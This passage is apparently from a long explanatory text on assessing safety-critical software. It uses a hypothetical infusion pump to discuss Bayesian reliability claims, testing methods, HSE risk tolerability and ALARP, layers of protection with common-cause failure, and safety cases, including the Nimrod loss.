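A thousand pumps would take about 11 years to reach 100 million hours. Because they all run the same software, either all of them have the fault or none do, so the 90% does not mean that nine pumps in ten are safe.

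### Assuming the worst about the rest

The assessor may be able to defend the 90% but have no good reason to choose a particular failure rate for the remaining 10%. Conservative Bayesian inference then uses the rate that gives the worst prediction. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a pump that fails very often would probably have failed during testing, and one that fails very rarely will probably not fail soon afterwards.

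Suppose the pump has run for some time without an overdose, and the assessor wants to know its chance of running for the same time again. With a starting probability of 90%, the least favourable assumption is that a faulty pump had a 49% chance of passing the first period. Its chance of passing both is then about 24%. The assessor's chance of a second clean period is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.24) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) = 97.4%

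The observer in the previous section who knew nothing about the software gave only even odds. The same calculation gives these results for other starting probabilities.

| Starting probability of fault-freeness | Guaranteed chance with no testing | Guaranteed chance after an equally long clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% |

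The clean run can also be shorter than the period ahead. With a starting probability of 90% and 1 million clean hours, the pump's chance of another 10 million is at least 92.7%. If it completes those without an overdose too, it has run for 11 million clean hours, and its chance of another 11 million is at least 97.4%.

Rushby and colleagues use the term "bootstrapping" for building confidence in an aircraft type in stages. Flight tests may provide only about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more in their lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction that far ahead, but they may be enough to support the first six months of service with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. The early passengers bear most of the risk that the starting probability was too high.

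An assessor may prefer to start with a belief about the failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure per demand is below 0.0005. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time, so the expert must allow for a failure probability of about 0.0105, or 21 times the claim. Fifty demands without a failure make constant failure very implausible and bring the figure down to 0.000573.

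More successful demands would bring the figure closer to 0.0005, but never below it. The expert has not said how far below 0.0005 the true value might be, so the method assumes that it is exactly 0.0005. This limit disappears if the expert also gives some probability, however small, to the software being fault-free. Enough successful demands can then bring the expert's confidence that it is fault-free as close to certainty as anyone wants.

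More cautious assumptions can require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that gives every possible failure probability equal weight. With that assumption, an assessor needs 4,602 successful demands to be 99% confident that the next 46 will succeed. They then suppose that the assessor will defend only the total weight in each of three ranges of failure probability, not how it is spread within them. In one example, this assessor needs 46,861 successful demands, about ten times as many.

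A single failure does more damage to a claim that software is fault-free than to a claim about its failure rate. If the software causes one overdose, it is not fault-free, and the first term of the survival formula becomes zero. An assessor who had stated only a probability that the software was fault-free could then no longer guarantee any chance of future success above zero, however many hours it ran without another failure.

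### Where the starting probability comes from

The 90% in these examples is a judgement, and someone who chooses 50% instead will get a much lower chance of a second clean period from the same test.

Bishop and colleagues reply that experts can defend this kind of judgement more easily than a claim that a faulty system will rarely fail. An expert can point to a simple task, a simple design and a proof, and conclude that the makers may have got everything right. It is harder to explain why a system too complex to be free of faults should still fail less than once in a billion hours. This reply is more convincing for the pump's small cut-off than for its whole controller.

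Past experience could support the number. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, then lowering it to allow for weak data. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw in their detailed requirements. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed this way. They acknowledged that both methods had weaknesses.

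The assumptions behind a proof also limit the starting probability that the pump's makers can defend. Suppose they estimate a 5% chance that the specification misses a way to cause an overdose, a 2% chance that their model of the pump is wrong in some way that matters, and a 0.1% chance that the proof tool is unsound. In the worst case these doubts add up to 7.1%, which leaves a starting probability of about 93%. Checking the specification with nurses and doctors could raise that figure much more than perfecting the proof tool, which would add only 0.1 percentage points.

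Experts had to make a similar judgement about the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran on software, and the original requirement was a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the tests, the analysis of the code and the quality of the development process supported that figure with enough confidence. A review found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim than before. The regulators accepted the software on that basis. Some time after they licensed the reactor, extensive tests that imitated real demands supported the 10⁻³ figure with high confidence.

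## Risk reduction: tolerable risk and layers of protection

Regulators accepted a lower reliability figure for the Sizewell B software partly because a simpler system backed it up. They were judging the risk from the whole plant. Engineers test for correctness to find out whether a program has faults, while a risk assessment covers how likely the system is to harm someone, how bad the harm would be, and whether that is acceptable. A program with known faults can therefore be acceptable if its failures are rare or mild, or if something else catches them before they cause harm.

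### Two jobs for testing

Testing can reduce risk by finding faults for programmers to remove, and can help estimate the remaining risk. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call these debug testing and operational testing. Debug testers choose the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures, such as boundary values. Operational testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and wait for failures to occur.

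To compare the two, Frankl and colleagues built a mathematical model around *failure regions*. A failure region is a set of inputs that a single repair would put right. Suppose an input in real use falls in a certain region with probability *q*, and a single test falls in it with probability *d*. The region has a (1 − *d*)^*T* chance of escaping *T* tests, so afterwards it still adds, on average,

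*q*(1 − *d*)^*T*

to the program's failure probability. For operational testers *d* equals *q*, because they draw from real use. Debug testers hope to make *d* much larger, which helps most if they manage it for the regions that users will often hit.

In one example, a program has one large failure region, which contains 1 input in 100, and five small ones, which each contain 1 input in 1,000. Its failure probability is therefore 0.015. To reduce that to 0.01, the makers must find either the large region or all five small ones, and they can run only six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

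| Result of six tests | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Average failure probability after repairs | 0.0144 | 0.0124 |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug tester almost always finds something to repair and on average leaves a slightly better program, but is less likely to reach the target. All six operational tests can find the large region, but only one of the debug tests can. A debug tester certain to hit every small region would always reach the target, but if the chance of hitting each one is 70%, the probability of reaching the target falls to 18%.

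Frankl and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, and their model also assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works. In another example, debug testing is good at finding the one large region but poor at finding the 19 small ones. It is slightly ahead after 400 tests, but operational testing overtakes it at about 1,300. After 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves a failure probability of 0.0007, compared with 0.0019 for debug testing.

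When a program is already very reliable, inputs drawn from real use almost never make it fail, so only debug testing is likely to improve it further. But debug testing cannot show how reliable the program has become, because the share of boundary tests that fail has no fixed relation to the number of failures per hour on a ward. The pump's makers therefore need both kinds of testing. They can test the controller with empty bags, blocked tubes and zero flows, and fix the faults they find. They can then run the unchanged code on a realistic mix of cases, and count only those hours towards a failure rate.

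The model ranks failure regions by how often users trigger them, not by how much harm the failures do, so the makers should also look for rare but lethal failures.

### How much risk is tolerable

Once the makers have estimated the risk, someone has to judge whether it is tolerable. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B public inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. The framework that followed can in principle cover any hazard. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE divides risks into three regions and gives rough boundaries for the risk of death.

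| Region | One person's risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | ruled out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | between that limit and 1 in a million | allowed if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | regulators usually ask for nothing more |

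HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter, since the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, the annual risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The pump's target is a rate per hour, so the risk to a patient depends on how long the pump is connected. At one harmful overdose per 10 million hours, a patient connected for 100 hours has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful overdose. For a patient connected all year, the chance is about 1 in 1,140. If every such overdose were fatal, that patient's risk of death would be almost nine times HSE's limit for members of the public. The comparison is rough, because that limit is for risks imposed on people in the wider interest of society, and a patient benefits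 directly from the pump. Even so, the target may be too weak for long-term care, although it looks strict for a surgical ward.

Risks in the middle region must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's definition from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could decline a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's guidance on cost–benefit analysis likewise requires a firm to adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

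Suppose a thousand pumps run continuously for ten years and cause one harmful overdose per 100 million hours, a tenth of the target rate. The expected total is about 0.88 overdoses, and an extra alarm would halve it. If every overdose is fatal and preventing a death is worth £1 million, HSE's benchmark in 2001, the alarm's benefit is about £440,000. At £100 a pump, the alarm costs £100,000 and the makers must fit it. At £1,000 a pump, it costs £1 million, more than twice the benefit. An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject it, but ALARP probably still requires it, because a cost about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At £20,000 a pump, the makers could refuse. They have to make this comparison even though the pump already meets its numerical target.

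A sensible ALARP decision also needs a believable failure rate for the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if one mechanical part fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers often give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the single part look like the only one worth improving. If they could justify only 10⁻² for the software, it and its backup would fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of the single part, and engineers should improve that pair first.

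### Integrity levels and their numbers

Engineers divide the target for a whole system among its safety functions. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these functions into four *safety integrity levels*. The table gives the failure rates for each level, as listed in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The last column gives the failure-free hours that would support the upper limit of each hourly range with 95% classical confidence, using calculations from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

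| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300 million |

The pump's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is the upper limit of level 3. Aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour is at the strict end of level 4. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft that each fly about nine hours a day for 30 years, or 100 million hours in total, have a one in ten chance of such a failure.

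IEC 61508 does not require developers to show that their software achieves the target failure rate, which Ladkin and Littlewood call an apparent oddity. A safety function at level 3 has to achieve the failure rate for that level, and part of this requirement applies to the software that carries it out. For the software, though, the standard recommends development methods instead of a demonstration. A developer can follow every recommended method and still have no evidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated this rate to an assessor. The aviation guidance DO-178C is more explicit, stating that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

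Daniels and Tudor think experience has vindicated the aviation practices anyway. They report nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and its successor, with about 27,000 commercial jets now flying. In that time, no investigation has blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This is a lot of evidence, since a fleet of that size, with each jet flying nine hours a day, would take about 34 years to fly the 3 billion hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. But the fleet was smaller for much of the period, and the record is an average over many different programs, so it does not give a failure rate for a new one.

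The record also leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. According to Daniels and Tudor, the aircraft's software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. They conclude that requirements are the main weakness and that developers should concentrate on improving them. That is fair as advice on where to direct effort, but a passenger safety target must also count these crashes.

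### Three layers for the pump

Makers who cannot show that a program has a very low failure rate can back it up with other safeguards. Each separate safeguard that can stop a failure from causing harm is a *layer of protection*.

Suppose the pump's controller commands a dangerously high speed once per 100,000 hours. The small cut-off described earlier then acts as a flow limiter and should stop the motor, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, an alarm sounds, and 1 time in 10 no nurse responds soon enough. If the three failures are independent, the rate of harmful overdoses is

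10⁻⁵ × 1/100 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten times better than the target, although the software alone is a hundred times worse. The makers can now test the software for 300,000 hours without a dangerous command, instead of testing the whole system for 30 million hours without an overdose. With a thousand pumps, that takes 12.5 days instead of 3.4 years.

They also have to test the other layers. For 95% confidence in each figure, they need about 300 trips of the limiter and 30 alarms on a working ward, all without a failure. Any of the three claims could be wrong, so in the worst case their confidence in all three is 85%. Raising that to 95% would take about 410,000 hours, 410 trips and 40 alarms, which is far less work than testing the whole system.

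A test of 12.5 days can miss faults that take longer to appear. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that it will run for two hours. If the pump's controller counts its readings in a 24-bit number, the count will overflow after 19.4 days of continuous use. All thousand pumps would finish their test about a week before the overflow. A hundred pumps running for 125 days would provide the same total running time and reach the overflow.

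### When the layers fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the limiter reads its maximum flow from the controller's memory, and 5% of the controller's dangerous failures also overwrite that number. The limiter then fails in those 5% of cases and, for unrelated reasons, in 1% of the other 95%. In total it fails in 5.95% of cases instead of 1%, so harmful overdoses become about six times as frequent.

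| Assumption | Harmful overdoses per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| 5% of software failures disable the limiter | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 60% |
| The same, with a limiter ten times as reliable | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 51% |
| 5% of software failures disable the limiter and the alarm | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 510% |

A more reliable limiter barely helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures. If the alarm uses the same stored maximum, the pump misses its target by a factor of five. Giving the limiter its own fixed maximum would reduce the risk far more than perfecting the rest of its design. The layers may also share a sensor. If an air bubble made that sensor read the flow as too low, the limiter and the alarm would miss the overdose too.

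The 5% is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of dangerous software failures disable the limiter, the makers would have to observe about 60 dangerous failures and see the limiter work every time. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take about 6 million hours. They could cause failures on purpose, but those might not affect the limiter the way real ones do.

The makers also cannot always list what their layers have in common. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an assessment of a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS, the satellite positioning system, and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Two layers could share a weakness like that without anyone knowing.

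Another kind of layer is a second program that does the same job. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system compares their outputs, for example by majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment used 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers' experiments had similar results. One likely reason is that separate teams find the same parts of a problem hard.

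Extra versions can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same data by Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions would fail 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, at the average failure rate in the experiment, the vote would have failed nearly 500 times less often. Voting cannot correct a mistake in the specification that all the teams received. When Daniels and Tudor wrote, the European and American aviation regulators still disagreed about using separately developed software.

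Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. In their example, three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run during a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance of a system failure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

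Even a very long test could not show that two highly reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments can disprove independence for programs that fail often, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm it for programs that hardly ever fail. The pump is an easier case, because its limiter needs to work only 99 times in 100 and its job is different from the controller's and much simpler.

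Littlewood and Rushby avoid part of the problem for systems in which one layer is very simple. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, explains the argument. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex layer fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple one has any fault. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most *p*_A × *p*_B. This holds even if the same demands are difficult for both layers, because whether the simple layer has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If the pump's makers are 99% sure that the limiter is fault-free, they can use the figure of 1 in 100 without assuming that its failures are unrelated to the controller's.

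An assessor's doubts about the two layers may still be linked, for instance because both teams could have misread the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that both layers fail for a common reason. With *P*_A and *P*_B as the assessor's average estimates for the two layers, the probability of a system failure becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

According to the chapter, the British nuclear industry does not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With that value for *C* and 10⁻³ for each layer, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. About 90% of this comes from common causes, so improving either layer would make little difference.

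### Who may accept a risk for other people

Even a correct calculation does not entitle anyone to impose the remaining risk. The pump's makers earn money from every sale and the hospital saves nurses' time, but any overdose harms the patient, who may be unconscious and unable to refuse. HSE observes that people increasingly expect a justification for risks that others impose on them, especially when some people bear more of the risk than others. Its upper limits on risk reflect the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whereas a pure comparison of costs and benefits would allow any risk to an individual if others gained enough.

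HSE does not claim the right to settle every such question. It considered what safeguards nuclear power stations should have, but left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Parliament also discussed the dangers of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. Layfield had said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

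Public concern about a risk does not always match its probability. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that offer adventure activities. A public consultation had supported the change, although the historical risk of death was low. One objection is that the same effort might have saved more lives elsewhere, and HSE warns that regulating in response to passing concerns carries heavy penalties. But it accepts that society may expect particular care from organisations that look after children. The public could reasonably expect the same for hospital patients, so the pump's makers should not be the only ones to decide what risk is acceptable.

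### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

Sometimes nobody has a defensible estimate of the risk to compare with a limit. HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could go wrong but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they have not thought of what could go wrong. To address ignorance, HSE consults people from many fields and publishes its reasoning early so that outsiders can challenge it.

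Under the *precautionary principle*, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. HSE applies it when evidence or a plausible account of the cause gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, but the information is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. Assessors work from a credible scenario, which may be the most likely bad outcome or the worst possible one. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, they can assume that it does and control it accordingly. HSE demands stricter measures as the uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible, and considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk.

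HSE acknowledges that precaution can go too far, because decisions based on unrealistic worst cases exaggerate risks, alarm the public and may cost far more than they are worth. Requiring a plausible cause excludes pure speculation, but experts can disagree about what is plausible. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

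Engineers can also limit harm without knowing how likely a failure is. HSE prefers avoiding a hazard to controlling it. It says it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because in some conditions the nuclear reaction speeds up when the cooling water turns to steam. That objection does not depend on how often the reactor's control system fails.

The pump's makers could do something similar by supplying bags that never hold more of the drug than a patient can safely receive at once. Even if the controller ran the motor at full speed and the limiter and alarm were both broken, one bag would not contain enough of the drug for a harmful overdose. But nurses would have to change the bags more often, and each change would be another chance to hang a bag of the wrong strength.

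## The safety case: how the argument is set out and challenged

The pump's makers could have a proof about the motor speed, hundreds of thousands of hours of test results and three layers of protection, but they still have to explain why these make the pump safe enough to sell. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Offshore oil and gas followed in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster.

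Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of model safety arguments for Britain's defence science laboratory, describe the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that the system has some property. *Evidence* is a fact that bears on a claim, such as a test result, and the *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Nobody can test a claim like "the pump is safe" directly, so people writing a safety case divide it into narrower *sub-claims* until evidence can support or refute each one. An *assumption* is a claim they make without support.

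Each step also needs a *side claim* to justify it. If the makers argue that the pump is safe because it is safe on adult wards and on children's wards, the side claim is that nobody uses it anywhere else. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of an outline to save space, but a real case has to state and justify them.

### A safety case for the pump

The top claim could be that the pump causes fewer than one harmful overdose per 10 million hours of use. It applies only to pumps running the software version the makers tested, on an ordinary hospital ward with trained nurses. It excludes patients who need a pump all year, for whom the target may be too weak. The sub-claims use the failure rates assumed earlier for the three layers of protection.

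| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What testing the pump can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The controller commands a dangerous speed less than once per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours of realistic use without a dangerous command | Most of the support |
| The flow limiter fails less than 1 time in 100 | 300 trips without a failure | Most of the support |
| Nurses miss fewer than 1 alarm in 10 | 30 alarms on a working ward, all answered in time | Most of the support, if the ward is typical |
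| The three layers almost never fail together | A design with separate sensors and stored limits | Can disprove it but hardly confirm it |
| The test conditions match the wards | Logs from pumps in hospitals | None, because every test result depends on it |
| Bags of the wrong strength cause less than one harmful overdose per 20 million hours | Pharmacy records and trials of the labelling | None |
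| The makers have missed no other important cause of overdoses | Hazard analysis with nurses and engineers, and past incident reports | Can add a cause to the list but not show that the list is complete |

Multiplying the rates for the controller, the limiter and the alarm gives 10⁻⁸ harmful overdoses per hour. Wrong bags may add 5 × 10⁻⁸. The pump's target is 10⁻⁷, so the remaining 4 × 10⁻⁸ has to cover failures that disable several layers at once and anything the makers have overlooked.

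The margin would disappear if 1 in 250 of the controller's dangerous failures also disabled the limiter and the alarm. To rule this out with 95% classical confidence, the makers would have to observe about 750 dangerous failures, which would take 75 million hours, compared with only 30 million to test the whole pump against its target. Dividing the claim therefore saves testing only if the makers can defend the independence of the layers by other means, such as pointing to separate parts in the design.

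The sub-claim about wrong bags concerns the hospital more than the pump, and no test of the pump can show how often nurses hang the wrong bag. The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives a similar example, in which a radiotherapy machine can avoid overdosing a patient only if its parts carry out commands, the patient keeps still and the staff put the right person on the bed. The report recommends writing such assumptions into the case so that people who know the hospital can check them.

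### Direct evidence or prescribed practice

Many regulators have instead certified software by checking that its developers followed prescribed methods, such as the test coverage rules in aviation. The National Research Council says in a report that there is no scientific basis for inferring a failure rate below one per billion hours from compliance with the strictest methods. Jackson, whose article on dependable software builds on that report, mentions a radiotherapy machine that gave fatal overdoses in Panama in 2001, although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it.

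Under the report's alternative, developers should start with an explicit claim that names the property that matters, the conditions it depends on and how far people may rely on it. For example, a railway might accept a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once every 10,000 hours, which only delays trains, but allow a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours. Somebody must also be able to check the claim. Jackson describes an American air traffic control system that the government specified could be down for no more than three seconds a year. Collecting the data to confirm that would have taken ten years, and the government later relaxed the limit to five minutes.

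Test results then support the claim only as far as the developers can explain the connection. A report that the pump's tests achieved 100% MC/DC, the strictest of the coverage measures, would not on its own support any sub-claim in the table. The developers could use it if they also showed that earlier controllers with the same coverage had failed less than once per 100,000 hours, but that would be a new sub-claim needing its own evidence.

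A case should also be much easier to check than to write. The National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it. Jackson adds that the case must leave no gaps for the reviewer to fill and must list every unproved assumption with the person responsible for it.

The two approaches overlap in practice. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended a mixture of broad goals and detailed rules. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. Even the National Research Council accepts that a case must rely partly on process, for instance to show that the software on sale is the software that engineers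 tested. The good record of airliner software is a reason not to dismiss prescribed methods.

Jackson and the National Research Council want developers to build the case along with the product. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that carmakers often leave writing it until the end. Developers who collect the evidence first tend to shape the argument around whatever they have. If the pump's makers outlined their case before designing the pump, they would see that the limiter needs a separate sensor while adding one was still cheap.

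### Looking for reasons to doubt

A *defeater* is a specific reason a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A log that shows the controller commanding a dangerous speed twice in one week would rebut the first sub-claim in the pump's case. Learning that a clean log leaves out commands shorter than a second would undercut the sub-claim, because the log might then be worthless as evidence even if the pump is safe.

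The makers must answer each defeater by showing that it does not apply, changing the pump or weakening the claim. For example, a reviewer might object that a short test of a thousand pumps ends before the controller's counter overflows. The makers could answer by running fewer pumps for longer. They would record the objection and the answer so that later reviewers could see what the first test had missed.

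Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes this search part of the case. Their goal in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. They approach it through logical soundness, probability, deliberate challenge and the risks that remain.

The logical check comes first. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) treat the reasoning from sub-claims to top claim as a logical proof, which is either sound or not. In the pump's safety case, the top claim must follow if every sub-claim is true. If the makers left out the sub-claim about wrong bags, the top claim would not follow, however well they had tested everything else.

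Probability is used in the step from evidence to a sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence has enough weight. One way to measure this is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the sub-claim were true and if it were false. A controller that commands a dangerous speed once per million hours has a 74% chance of passing a 300,000-hour test. One that does so once per 50,000 hours has a 0.25% chance, so a pass favours the safer controller by about 300 to 1. A certificate showing that the programmers had attended a safety course would be almost equally likely whether the sub-claim were true or false, so it would carry very little weight.

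Reviewers can deliberately challenge the safety case by writing a *countercase*, the strongest argument they can make that the system is unsafe. A reviewer of the pump might start with air bubbles, since a bubble could cause errors in every layer that relies on the same flow sensor. Any doubts that remain become residual risks, and the people responsible must decide whether to accept them.

### Whether to attach a number to the whole argument

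To combine the probabilities of the sub-claims into one figure for the top claim, the pump's makers would need to know how their doubts are related, which is harder to judge than any one of the sub-claims. Suppose they give each of the seven sub-claims a 95% probability. If their doubts are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives 70% for the top claim. If no two sub-claims could be false together, the figure is 65%. If all the doubts come from a single possible mistake, such as a misunderstanding of how nurses use the pump, it is 95%.

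Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, try to represent such relations with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each statement has a probability that depends on the statements linked to it. Other researchers have proposed different methods of calculation. NASA (2016) examined methods of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Their inventors usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a comparison with past cases, and NASA found that the methods could also give implausible answers.

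Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position, using probabilities only once the argument is logically sound. This avoids the worst mistake, letting strong evidence for six sub-claims hide the absence of a seventh, but information about how the doubts are related is still missing. For the pump, the calculation may be more useful for comparing improvements than for deciding whether to sell. Even if nobody believes the final percentage, it can show that better evidence about wrong bags would help more than another million hours of testing the controller.

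### The Nimrod and the conclusion reached in advance

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. People who want to support a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the main problems Leveson sees in the practice. An engineer who has to show that the pump's limiter works might run 300 trips and stop, and so miss the air bubble that they might have thought of if they had been looking for ways it could fail.

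In a later article, *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) add that reviewing safety after the design is finished makes this worse. Major changes are very expensive by then, so developers have a strong incentive to look for a small patch they can argue is "safe enough".

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. It caught fire soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Design changes from the 1960s onwards had created the danger, and the RAF had come to treat fuel leaks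 as normal.

The Nimrod's manufacturer had completed a safety case for it shortly before the aircraft was lost. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years. It left 40% of the hazards open or without proper controls, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials approved it during a slide presentation. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

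Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones, and contained what customers wanted to hear. Diagrams did not necessarily help. He had seen some that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives "false comfort". He recommended shorter documents, written by the organisation that operates the equipment, with a major role for its crews and mechanics. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would ask what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

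The Nimrod's safety case gave officials a reason to stop looking for a danger that was already decades old. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but how often they do is an open question.

### Independent challenge and the evidence on results

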